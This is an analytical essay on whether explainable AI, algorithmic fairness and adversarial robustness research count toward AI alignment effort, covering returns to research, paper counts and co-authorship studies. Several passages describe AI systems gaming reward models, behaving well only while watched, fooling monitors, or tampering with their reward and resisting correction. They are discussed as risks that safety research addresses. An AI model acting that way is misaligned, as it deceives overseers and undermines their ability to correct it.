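# Whether explainable AI, fairness and adversarial robustness research count as work on AI alignment

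## What the alignment effort stock is and why its boundary matters

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people it works for want. The researcher Paul Christiano gave roughly this definition on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, and called the property "intent alignment". Under this definition, a system is misaligned if it understands an instruction but works towards something else, but not if it tries to follow the instruction and misreads it. Some researchers use the word more broadly, to include helping people work out what they value. AI safety is a broader term still. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple account on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, and they argue that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk in ways that do not fit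 it.

The effort stock of a problem is all the work done so far that bears on it, measured in papers, researcher-years or money. Its size matters to anyone deciding where the next researcher or the next dollar should go, because people tend to take the best opportunities first and leave harder ones to those who come later. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, therefore scores a problem on how few resources already go to it, as well as on its scale and on how solvable it is. (The guide counts yearly effort instead of the accumulated stock. For a field that grows at a steady percentage rate the two rise in proportion.)

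The stock of alignment effort is hard to measure because people disagree about which research belongs in it. Every definition includes core alignment work, meaning research whose stated aim is alignment. The disagreement is over the academic literatures on explainable AI, algorithmic fairness and adversarial examples, which are far larger and were mostly written with other aims. Public arguments often use narrow counts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. An undated forum discussion, *Is AI safety still neglected*, includes an estimate of fewer than 200 people thinking about AI safety full time. The 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* objected to earlier figures of this kind, arguing that they leave out academic research on neighbouring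 problems and that AI safety is less neglected than it looks.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

How much this disagreement matters depends on how fast returns diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, worked out an influential answer in a series of posts and in a 2014 talk, *Prioritising under uncertainty*. He starts with a single problem, such as proving or disproving a mathematical conjecture. The problem has a difficulty D, which is the number of units of work people must put in before they have any of the solution, at which point they have all of it.

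Nobody knows D in advance, often not even its order of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt offers a rough test for uncertainty of this kind: there is no amount X such that one puts more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X. Under uncertainty that wide, he proposes spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from x, the least work that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is then

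ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose the solution could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each of the four factors of ten in that range gets a 25% chance. The first 100 researcher-years then have a 25% chance of being enough, and the first 1,000 have a 50% chance. Every doubling of the total adds the same 7.5 percentage points, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. But the second of these doublings takes a hundred times as much work, so each researcher-year in it adds a hundredth as much to the chance of success. In general, if the range runs from x to y and z researcher-years have been done, the next one adds a chance of 1/(zw), where w is ln(y/x).

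People who have worked on a problem and failed also know that D is larger than what they have spent. When Cotton-Barratt accounts for this, the chance that the next unit solves the problem becomes 1/(z(ln y − ln z)). In the example, that is about 0.14% after 100 fruitless researcher-years and 0.022% after 1,000. The chance falls by a factor of 6.7, whereas the simpler formula gives 10. The tenfold figure is therefore an approximation even within his model, and he notes that the even spread is "never exactly true".

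Alignment may well be many problems with many partial solutions. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, makes the same claim for whole fields, but for a different reason. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 unit of effort each to solve, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved ten after 10 units, twenty after 110 and thirty after 1,110. Each batch brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much effort as the one before. The logarithm here describes the field's actual progress, whereas in the single-problem case it described what people should expect beforehand.

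The argument holds only if the difficulties of problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, a problem's difficulty isn't strongly linked to the value of solving it, and no single discovery in the field matters far more than the rest. Alignment could be a field that depends on one discovery, and for such fields Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the single-problem model.

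Researchers do not know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to check the opposite extreme, where researchers work on all the problems at once. It had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. The marginal return after 1,000 units was about a quarter of what it was after 200, while logarithmic returns would make it a fifth. The fit got worse towards the end of the field. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of only 1.4, while the logarithm gives 2. With 200 problems, which left more of the field still to do, the factor was 1.9.

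### What the boundary does to the next unit of work

Write B for the total benefit from a field and R for its effort stock. Logarithmic returns mean

B = a log(R) + c,

where a says how much a given proportional increase in effort is worth and c is a constant. With natural logarithms, one more unit of work adds a ln(R + 1) − a ln(R), which for large R is very nearly a/R. That is the marginal value of work in the field. Doubling the stock adds a ln 2 wherever one starts.

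Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 100 units of benefit, core alignment work amounts to 1,000 researcher-years, and the three neighbouring fields amount to another 9,000. Someone who counts only the core work values the next researcher-year at 100/1,000, or 0.1. Someone who counts everything values it at 100/10,000, or 0.01. The second estimate is ten times lower, even though both people are looking at the same papers and the same open problems.

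The benefit of an extra researcher-year cannot depend on how we count existing effort, and the error here comes from both people using the same a. 80,000 Hours makes this point about indirect effort, meaning work on a neighbouring problem that happens to help with this one. In its example, little money goes directly to preventing ageing, and most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research in general. The guide usually counts only direct effort and compensates by giving the problem a lower solvability score, since doubling a small direct effort will not achieve much when others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

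The correction also works in the invented example. If all 10,000 researcher-years bear equally on alignment, doubling the core work raises the true stock only from 10,000 to 11,000, which is worth 100 × ln(1.1), or about 9.5. The person with the narrow count, using the same a, expected 69. If they lower that estimate to 9.5 and divide it by the 1,000 added researcher-years, they get about 0.0095 per researcher-year, close to the answer from the wide count.

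So the boundary would do no harm if people always estimated a to match the stock they had counted, as they can in some fields. In Cotton-Barratt's example of medical research, if investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% of extra resources adds about 0.6 months. Alignment has no agreed measure of progress like life expectancy, so people may use a default value of a instead. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay from May 2022, argues that if returns are logarithmic, the tractability of most problems is within a factor of ten of a baseline 10% chance of solution per doubling of resources. This default is a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about a problem, but it does not adjust when the counted stock changes, so a tenfold difference in counting changes the answer tenfold.

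The same thing happens when people compare problems. One argument in the forum discussion *Is AI safety still neglected* is that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk, and returns are logarithmic, it should get ten times the resources. Whether it already does depends on whether a thousand papers on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, count as AI safety research. It depends just as much on whether ordinary virology and vaccine research count as work on biological risk, because using a wider boundary for only one of the problems would bias the comparison.

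The evidence for logarithmic returns comes from other fields, and much of it is indirect. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the whole cause. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. Alignment is a young field, and if its returns follow a square root, a stock ten times larger makes the next unit about 3.2 times less valuable, compared with ten times less valuable under a logarithm.

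Some problems also plainly do not fit the model. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that raising COVID-19 vaccine funding from $1 million to $2 million would not have appreciably changed the chance of vaccinating the world, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Cotton-Barratt calls his law a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one. It is a rule of thumb for people who know little about the details of a problem, and people who know more should use what they know.

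### The three fields

Explainable AI is research on methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output. Rule-based programs of the 1970s could print the hand-written rules behind a conclusion, but a neural network has no such rules. The field grew quickly from about 2016, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a large programme in it. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, an explanation method might show that two missed payments counted heavily against the applicant and that a steady income counted slightly in favour. Explanations of this type, which score each part of the input for its influence on the output, are called feature attributions.

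Adversarial robustness research studies inputs that someone has slightly changed to make a model get them wrong, and looks for models that withstand them. Security researchers had studied spammers who reword messages to get past filters since the early 2000s. The modern field took off at the end of 2013, when researchers at Google and elsewhere showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists adversarial robustness with dishonesty and reward hacking (a system earning its training reward in ways its designers did not intend) as challenges that nobody has fully solved. A strict definition of alignment might not group these problems together.

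Algorithmic fairness is research on measuring and reducing unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. The field had small workshops by 2014, and interest grew sharply in 2016 after the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people had been rated high risk about twice as often as white people. The firm behind the score answered that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending in both groups. Much of the field's early mathematics came from asking whether a score can meet both standards at once.

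### Counting past work and choosing new work

Whether past work in one of these fields bears on alignment is a separate question from whether someone should now join that field. People easily confuse the two, because saying that robustness research "counts" sounds like recommending it. In the formula, past work is part of R. A recommendation concerns the next unit of work, which may be worth more or less than the average of what came before. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* suggests treating past and future contributions separately because a general field may supply useful tools early on, then develop in its own directions, so that less and less of its new work helps with the neighbouring problem.

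Someone can therefore count ten years of work on adversarial examples in the stock and still advise a student against adding an eleventh. A field could also have contributed almost nothing to alignment so far and still contain one neglected line of work that would help a good deal. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Ace, 2023) makes the general point that a crowded problem can have approaches that hardly anyone has tried. Personal fit is another reason to separate whether past work counts from whether someone should do more of it. 80,000 Hours reckons that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which for a particular person could outweigh the tenfold effect of the boundary.

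The size of the stock depends on whether past work in the three fields counts in full, not at all, or in part. In the invented example, counting it in full makes the stock 10,000 researcher-years, while the narrow count, which leaves it out, gives 1,000. Counting it in part means giving each field a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of its work carries over to alignment. At a weight of 0.2 for all three, the stock is 2,800 researcher-years, and the next researcher-year is worth 2.8 times less than on the narrow count.

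## How many people and papers each definition counts

The numbers in the example above were invented. Published counts range from 80 papers to about 45,000. Much of that gap comes from where people looked for papers, and only part from what they chose to include. Nearly all the counts cover AI safety as a whole, so even the small totals include some work that a strict definition of alignment would leave out.

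### Narrow counts

A 2025 estimate put the equivalent of about 600 people working full time in technical AI safety, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author listed 70 technical organisations and used each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and research output to guess how many people there worked on safety. The total for the 67 organisations still active in 2025 was 604. At large companies, the author counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, which is research on how models work internally. The total therefore leaves out an engineer at such a company who spends one day a week on safety. It also leaves out a university researcher who studies saliency maps, unless their group is on the list.

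One reader found an organisation listed twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Another pointed out that the 2025 version shows more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 version showed fewer than 50. That reader suggested that, if past revisions are a guide, the present total may be 50% to 100% too low. Some of that revision comes from a change of method. The new version uses each organisation's present staff number for every year since its founding, which makes the figures for early years too high.

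The formula in the previous section depends on accumulated work. According to the same estimate, the technical field is growing by 21% a year. A field that reaches 600 people after steady growth at that rate has accumulated roughly 3,000 researcher-years.

The narrowest count of papers comes from Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), who found 80 papers relevant to "safe AI development" published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They define the term as developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The count limits both the subject and the employer, so it would leave out a professor who wrote on the same subject.

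### Broad counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with minimal adverse side effects. Its list of topics that usually qualify includes adversarial examples, explainability and undesired bias, as well as alignment with human values and intentions. The list also includes testing deployed systems, training users, and AI that coordinates well with people, much of which falls outside alignment, explainable AI, fairness and adversarial robustness.

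The definition also excludes papers arguing about which standard of fairness is right, though it counts a method for making a lending model meet a particular standard. It ordinarily excludes research agendas too, although some of the best-known core alignment work takes that form. So ETO's total adds three fields to the narrow count but leaves out some of the work in it.

To apply the definition to a whole literature, CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then built rules from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran it over the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces false positives and asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

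ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, still about 2% because AI research overall also grew. The two periods share five years, so the totals cannot be added. ETO's list of notable clusters within AI safety includes algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, along with data poisoning and gender bias. ETO chose these clusters because they were prominent and growing fast, so the list does not show how much of the total each field accounts for.

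In a 2022 CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya looked for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to work out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback). They used a map that groups papers by how they cite one another, then read samples to estimate how much of each cluster was relevant. The eight clusters they kept had 15,197 papers: 6,154 in three robustness clusters, 5,004 in two interpretability clusters and 4,039 in three reward learning clusters. One of the robustness clusters, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya did not search for fairness.

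Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers about AI risk and the future of AI, and judged 41% of them, or about 520, relevant to AI safety. The same calculation for robustness and interpretability gives about 9,800 relevant papers, roughly 19 times as many. This is one of the few comparisons that uses a single method on both sides of the boundary, but the ratio is probably too high if the AI risk cluster is taken to represent core alignment work. Some core work will have been in the reward learning clusters, and some in clusters on ordinary reinforcement learning that they left out.

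Of the three research areas Toner and Acharya examined, reward learning is the closest in subject to alignment, since it concerns how a machine can learn what people want. But they thought it fitted the idea of AI safety more awkwardly than the other two, because much of the work they read had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

Search terms can matter as much as definitions. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early count based on three academic databases, found that interpretability and explainable AI had contributed more than any other topic to the growth of AI safety up to 2019, while fairness had grown only slightly. But the search for fairness papers also required the word "ethics", which a technical paper on bias in a classifier may never use. The search for adversarial robustness required only "adversarial examples". This difference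 may explain much of the gap between fairness and adversarial robustness in the results.

### Counts in between

A 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, in the sense of risks from advanced systems and misalignment; explainable AI, truthfulness and reliability; fairness and ethics; and general capabilities.

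The safety class has 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. The largest subjects are interpretability with 657 papers, alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) with 457, adversarial robustness with 298, and red-teaming (having people or programs try to make a model misbehave) with 286. Excluding interpretability and adversarial robustness leaves 1,373 papers. The class excludes explainable AI and fairness by name, but over a quarter of its papers are on interpretability, which is hard for a classifier to distinguish from explainable AI when reading an abstract.

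Nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.0% in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which is still to come. ETO's figures stop at the end of 2023, so dividing a recent narrow count by ETO's total compares different periods.

Corm (2026), in *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, found papers by citation instead. Corm started with about 350 known AI safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had the AI model Claude read the ones it was confident belonged to the field. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. Corm points out that it leans towards the topics of the first 350, and it also under-represents blog posts. Corm thinks most of the papers are not substantive, but a count gives weak papers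 the same weight as good ones.

| Count | Where and when | Total | Treatment of the three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 headcount | Listed safety organisations, 2025 | About 600 full-time equivalents | Counted only where a listed organisation does the work |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three AI companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 papers | Counted only if relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents |
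| 2026 conference count | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 papers | Some robustness in; explainable AI and fairness out |
| Corm | Papers citing known safety papers, since 2020 | Close to 4,000 papers | Left to Claude's judgement |
| Toner and Acharya | Eight citation clusters, map of 2021 | 15,197 papers | Robustness and explainable AI in; fairness not searched for |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 articles | All three in, apart from theory about what fairness is |

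### Why the totals differ so much

The conference count includes 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO's total for 2018 to 2023 is about 200 times as large, mostly because ETO searched far more journals and conferences. The 215 papers are 0.9% of what the three conferences accepted in those years, while ETO's articles are about 2% of AI research, so the broad definition gives a share only about twice as large.

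The comparison is still loose, since AI research at large includes many applied papers that these conferences would not take. A better test is to apply two definitions to the same conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts papers on either AI safety or AI ethics, with fairness under ethics. It found 2,046 at ICLR from 2020 to 2025 and at ICML and NeurIPS from 2020 to 2024. The conference count has 576 safety papers for 2020 to 2024, or 1,320 with all of 2025 included. The wider definition therefore covers between 1.5 and 3.6 times as many papers from nearly the same set. A definition that included every paper on adversarial examples would probably cover more still, because Roytburg and Miller searched for that area with general keywords such as "AI robustness" and "adversarial testing".

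Estimating the number of people from the number of papers is harder. A paper count covers several years and a headcount covers one moment, but that is easy to correct for. The bigger problem is that the two counts mostly cover different people. Among the conference safety papers whose full text was available, about 600 of some 2,300 have a verified link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the compilers' list. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had such a link, and in 2026, 150 of 954 did. These figures are lower bounds because the list is incomplete. Most people who write safety papers for these conferences now seem to work outside the organisations that a headcount would start from.

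Roytburg and Miller's full set of papers, from twelve conferences, has 20,690 authors, of whom only 4,564 appear on more than one paper. Counting all 20,690 as AI safety or ethics researchers would be far too broad, but excluding everyone with only one paper would leave out real work.

Converting papers into researcher-years therefore requires a guess about how much labour goes into each paper. If the average is half a researcher-year, ETO's 45,000 articles represent 22,500 researcher-years, about seven times the 3,000 suggested by the headcount. If the average is two researcher-years, they represent 90,000, or thirty times. Research that never becomes a paper shifts the comparison in the other direction, and it is probably more common in core alignment work, where people often publish on blogs. Headcounts also leave out the alignment research that AI agents now do. *Automated Researchers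 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes groups of five agents that proposed and tested training methods against ten kinds of failure, including social bias.

### Whether the two camps work together

Roytburg and Miller reported a deep split between researchers on the two sides of the boundary, with 83.1% of collaborations staying within one side. If researchers regularly worked together across the boundary, it would be easier to believe that work on one side adds to the other.

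The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on labelled papers, this filter wrongly accepted 41% of the unrelated ones as safety and 56% as ethics, so a language model read the matches and removed the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. In two checks of 120 of the language model's decisions, human annotators agreed with it on 109 and 113.

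Roytburg and Miller then labelled a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that person's papers together. The 83.1% is the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same camp, among authors with at least two papers.

Of those authors, 51% are mixed and so belong to neither camp. The overall figure of 83.1% for links that stay within a camp appears to leave out mixed authors. It is higher than the figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), which would be odd for an average, but the three figures are consistent if links involving mixed authors are excluded. Suppose there are 277 links within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between the two. Then 277 of the 377 links involving a safety author stay within safety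 (73.5%), and 214 of the 314 involving an ethics author stay within ethics (68.2%). Overall, 491 of 591 links stay within a camp (83.1%). This share is higher because each link between the camps is included in both camps' totals but only once in the overall total. The same arithmetic reproduces the percentages that Roytburg and Miller give after removing the best-connected authors.

On this reading, the finding is about specialists. These pure authors collaborate within their own camp more often than chance would predict, since random links among them would stay within a camp only about half the time. The finding does not show that four in five collaborations across the whole field happen inside safety or inside ethics.

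The 51% figure also needs caution, because a single ethics keyword in a long list of safety papers classifies an author as mixed, and people who write more papers have more chances to use one. Among all 20,690 authors, including those with one paper, only 18.3% are mixed, as are 9.5% of the papers.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, leaving the network unchanged, the top 1% lay on 52.9% of the paths. For the top 5%, the figures are 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with the shuffled ones. These differences are statistically significant but small, which suggests that most of the concentration would appear between any two groups in a network of this shape. Removing the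 100 best-connected authors reduces the top 1% figure to zero, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility, but it also falls to zero with shuffled labels.

Their measure of distance is also less clear than it looks. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Safety stands out, with 23.6% of pairs within the group connected.

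Co-authorship is a poor guide to influence, because a researcher can take a method from a paper without meeting the people who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their results do not rule out such an exchange of ideas. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the subjects of papers instead of their authors and found the two literatures growing more alike.

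Roytburg and Miller also divide the field in a different place from the boundary of the alignment effort stock. Their safety keywords include "interpretability", "explainability" and "AI robustness", so a paper on saliency maps can easily count as pure safety. If its author then wrote a paper with an alignment researcher, that would count as collaboration within the safety camp. Of the three neighbouring fields, only fairness clearly falls outside that camp, so the result is mainly evidence about fairness.

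## The case for counting the three fields in full

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "AI safety" should mean any work that aims to reduce harm from AI. They think this is the best concept to have because it lets people judge each piece of work by its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between social harms and catastrophes. Under this definition, research on a biased lending model fully counts as AI safety research.

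But AI safety is broader than alignment, and the test is based on a project's aims, not on whether its results bear on alignment. A paper can reduce harm from lending models without containing anything useful to alignment researchers. To count the three fields in full as alignment work, one has to show that they deal with the same problem as alignment research.

### What the published research covers

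Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed published safety research to see which risks it covers. They searched two academic databases for papers with a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage of a system's life, such as design, training or deletion. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then read full texts, and kept 383 papers. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or had results that applied only to one narrow use.

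They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, listed here from most to least common:

1. Noise and outliers: corrupted inputs or wrong labels make a model less accurate.
2. Lack of monitoring: people cannot see what a system is doing or why. Explainable AI belongs here.
3. System misspecification: designers get the requirements wrong, or the requirements change.
4. Lack of control enforcement: this includes agents whose goals differ from people's preferences.
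5. Unsafe exploration: an agent takes harmful actions while it is learning.
6. Adversarial attacks: someone alters inputs or training data to make a model fail.
7. Non-stationary distributions: conditions change after training.
8. Undesirable behaviour: this includes agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy and that very few deal explicitly with extinction. She and Gyevnar conclude that AI safety research extends ordinary engineering safety. Work on keeping agents within limits resembles control theory, work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on attacks resembles cybersecurity. If they are right, alignment is a recent part of a long effort to make machines dependable, and defining it narrowly separates researchers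 who work on the same problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count rests on a similar view.

Much of this result depends on the search terms. A search for "robust" will find robustness research, but none of the terms referred to fairness or explanation. The list of risk types also leaves out unfair treatment, so the review is weak evidence about fairness. The rule about motivation helps the case somewhat, because the writers of the 383 papers gave safety as a reason themselves. But the rule also excluded papers on robustness and explanation whose writers gave no such reason, and those are the papers whose status people dispute.

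The search also closed on 1 November 2023, and it left out most preprints as well as forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both limits. Much core alignment work appears only in preprints or on these forums, so it probably makes up a larger share of safety research than the review suggests.

Not everyone who favours a wide boundary accepts the comparison with engineering. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect that software methods will not carry over to machine learning. They base their case for robustness research on how people train AI systems.

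### Why a reward model has to withstand attack

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. They treat robustness as separate from alignment, but argue that alignment depends on robustness because of how developers give systems their goals.

Nobody can write out human goals as a formula. Developers can instead train a network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a system's behaviour, and then train the system to earn high ratings from the reward model. The reward model is a stand-in for what people want. Training the system is a search for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that the reward model rates highly by mistake.

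A reward model's score for an action x can be written as r(x) + e(x), where r(x) is the rating people would give if they understood the action fully and e(x) is the model's error. A high score can come from either part. If a question has a million possible answers and the reward model badly overrates ten of them, someone who checks a thousand at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten. A system that searches the whole million for the highest score will choose one of the ten whenever they outscore the good answers.

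An attacker looking for a change that makes a classifier misread an image is running the same kind of search. Most research on adversarial examples limits the attacker to small changes. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that this limit will not hold for a system gaming its reward, which does not need to keep its changes small or hidden from people. They therefore want research on large attacks and on kinds of attack that nobody has specified in advance.

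An AI system that learns to fool the reward model scoring it is misaligned, because it is working towards high scores instead of what people want. If the reward model is hard enough to fool, the easiest way to score well may be to do what people want. The same argument applies to programs that monitor an AI for harmful behaviour, since a system could learn to fool those too.

In a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and his co-author argue for studying images on the grounds that researchers should practise against the strongest attackers available. An attacker with access to an image classifier can calculate how to adjust every pixel to increase the error, whereas attacks on text were weaker when the post was written. As AI systems become more capable, they will also become stronger attackers.

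### A risk sheet for adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a 15-question questionnaire to show how a particular piece of research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, and filled it in for five papers. One is the 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that made adversarial training a standard method. In this method, an adversary alters each training image within a set limit to make the network fail, and the network learns from the altered images.

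In the first half of the sheet, on long-term effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that an advanced AI optimising a stand-in for human goals is like an attacker who can see every weight in the network. Madry's method does well against such attackers, so it could help people build objectives that are harder to game. They concede that a limit on pixel changes may mean nothing for a reward model, but say the method could still work with a suitable measure of distance, though they do not propose one. They also list indirect benefits, such as better-protected monitoring tools and a shared measure of progress that attracts other researchers.

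When asked about the stakes, they describe an AI with power over people's lives that scores well while doing something nobody wanted. They also tick the box for methods that trade off against capability or economic value. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and costs more, so most image classifiers in real use did not have it.

The second half is whether the method improves safety more than general capability. This matters because more capable models often do better on safety measures anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both a safety goal, such as accuracy under attack, and general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A method improves the balance between safety and capability if it raises the safety measure without raising the general one. If both rise, the method may have made the model no safer than ordinary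 progress would have.

Adversarial training passes because it raises accuracy under attack and lowers ordinary accuracy. The sheet also has a question about how the work could speed up capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models in general, but they regard this as a one-off gain that was not part of Madry's paper.

Some core alignment work does worse on this test. When developers train a language model on people's preferences between summaries or pieces of code, they also make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. A paper on adversarial examples can therefore be more clearly about safety than a paper whose stated aim is alignment. This is a good argument against using stated aims alone to decide what counts as alignment work.

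The test is less useful for deciding how much a paper counts. It can show that a method is not capabilities research under another name, but a defence can pass just as easily if nobody adopts it. The sheet also covers only one paper, an unusually influential one, while the wide count includes thousands of others.

Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the existing literature as work already done. They score adversarial robustness and transparency, their term for making models understandable, three out of three for importance but only one for neglectedness. If returns to research are logarithmic, the low neglectedness score implies that another researcher would add less.

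They measure reliability in nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, and this could lead to a different conclusion. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is the same every year, each extra nine makes it ten times rarer, and civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. If each extra nine also takes ten times as much total effort, the expected lifetime grows in proportion to effort, and the next researcher-year is worth the same whether 1,000 or 10,000 have already been spent. But this depends on the risk continuing indefinitely. If people have to get alignment right only once, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, and the next nine adds only 0.09.

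### Problems the fields have in common

The argument about reward models covers only robustness. The case for explainable AI and fairness rests more on problems that they share with alignment.

One reason is that neural networks are opaque, and developers can test them only on particular cases. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that an AI could learn to behave well only while people are watching, much as Volkswagen built cars to cheat emissions tests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that fairness researchers have a similar difficulty, because on some definitions discrimination depends on how a model reaches its decision. A lender who needs to know whether a model is using postcodes as a stand-in for race may be unable to tell from its outputs alone, and the same is true of a developer who needs to know whether a model is deceiving its testers.

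People train systems on what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Some online platforms maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and ended up with addicted users. In a boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way and crashing into other boats. A hiring model trained to match managers' past decisions can go wrong for the same reason, since it will learn their prejudices along with their judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues include fairness among the values that AI systems should learn to represent.

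Systems also fail in conditions that their training did not cover. A self-driving car that recognises stop signs may mishandle one that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. A diagnostic model trained mostly on one group of patients may do badly on another, which is both a robustness problem and a fairness problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. This is closer to misalignment, because the assistant is competent but pursues the wrong goal.

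### Whether the solutions carry over

Two problems can fit the same description and still need different solutions. Malaria and influenza both cause fever, but a drug that kills the malaria parasite will not cure influenza. Similarly, a method that identifies which pixels led to an image's classification may not help determine whether a language model is lying.

Some of the evidence for this objection comes from people who want the fields to count. In a post, Hendrycks and his co-author list criticisms that they do not necessarily endorse, including that little knowledge seemed to pass between robustness research on images and on text. If methods transferred poorly between these two kinds of adversarial example, nobody should assume that they would work on reward models. Hendrycks and his co-author's own assessment of explanation methods is harsher. They describe nearly all work on saliency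 maps as "known to be bad" and say that transparency research had missed its own goals, such as finding a function deliberately hidden in a model.

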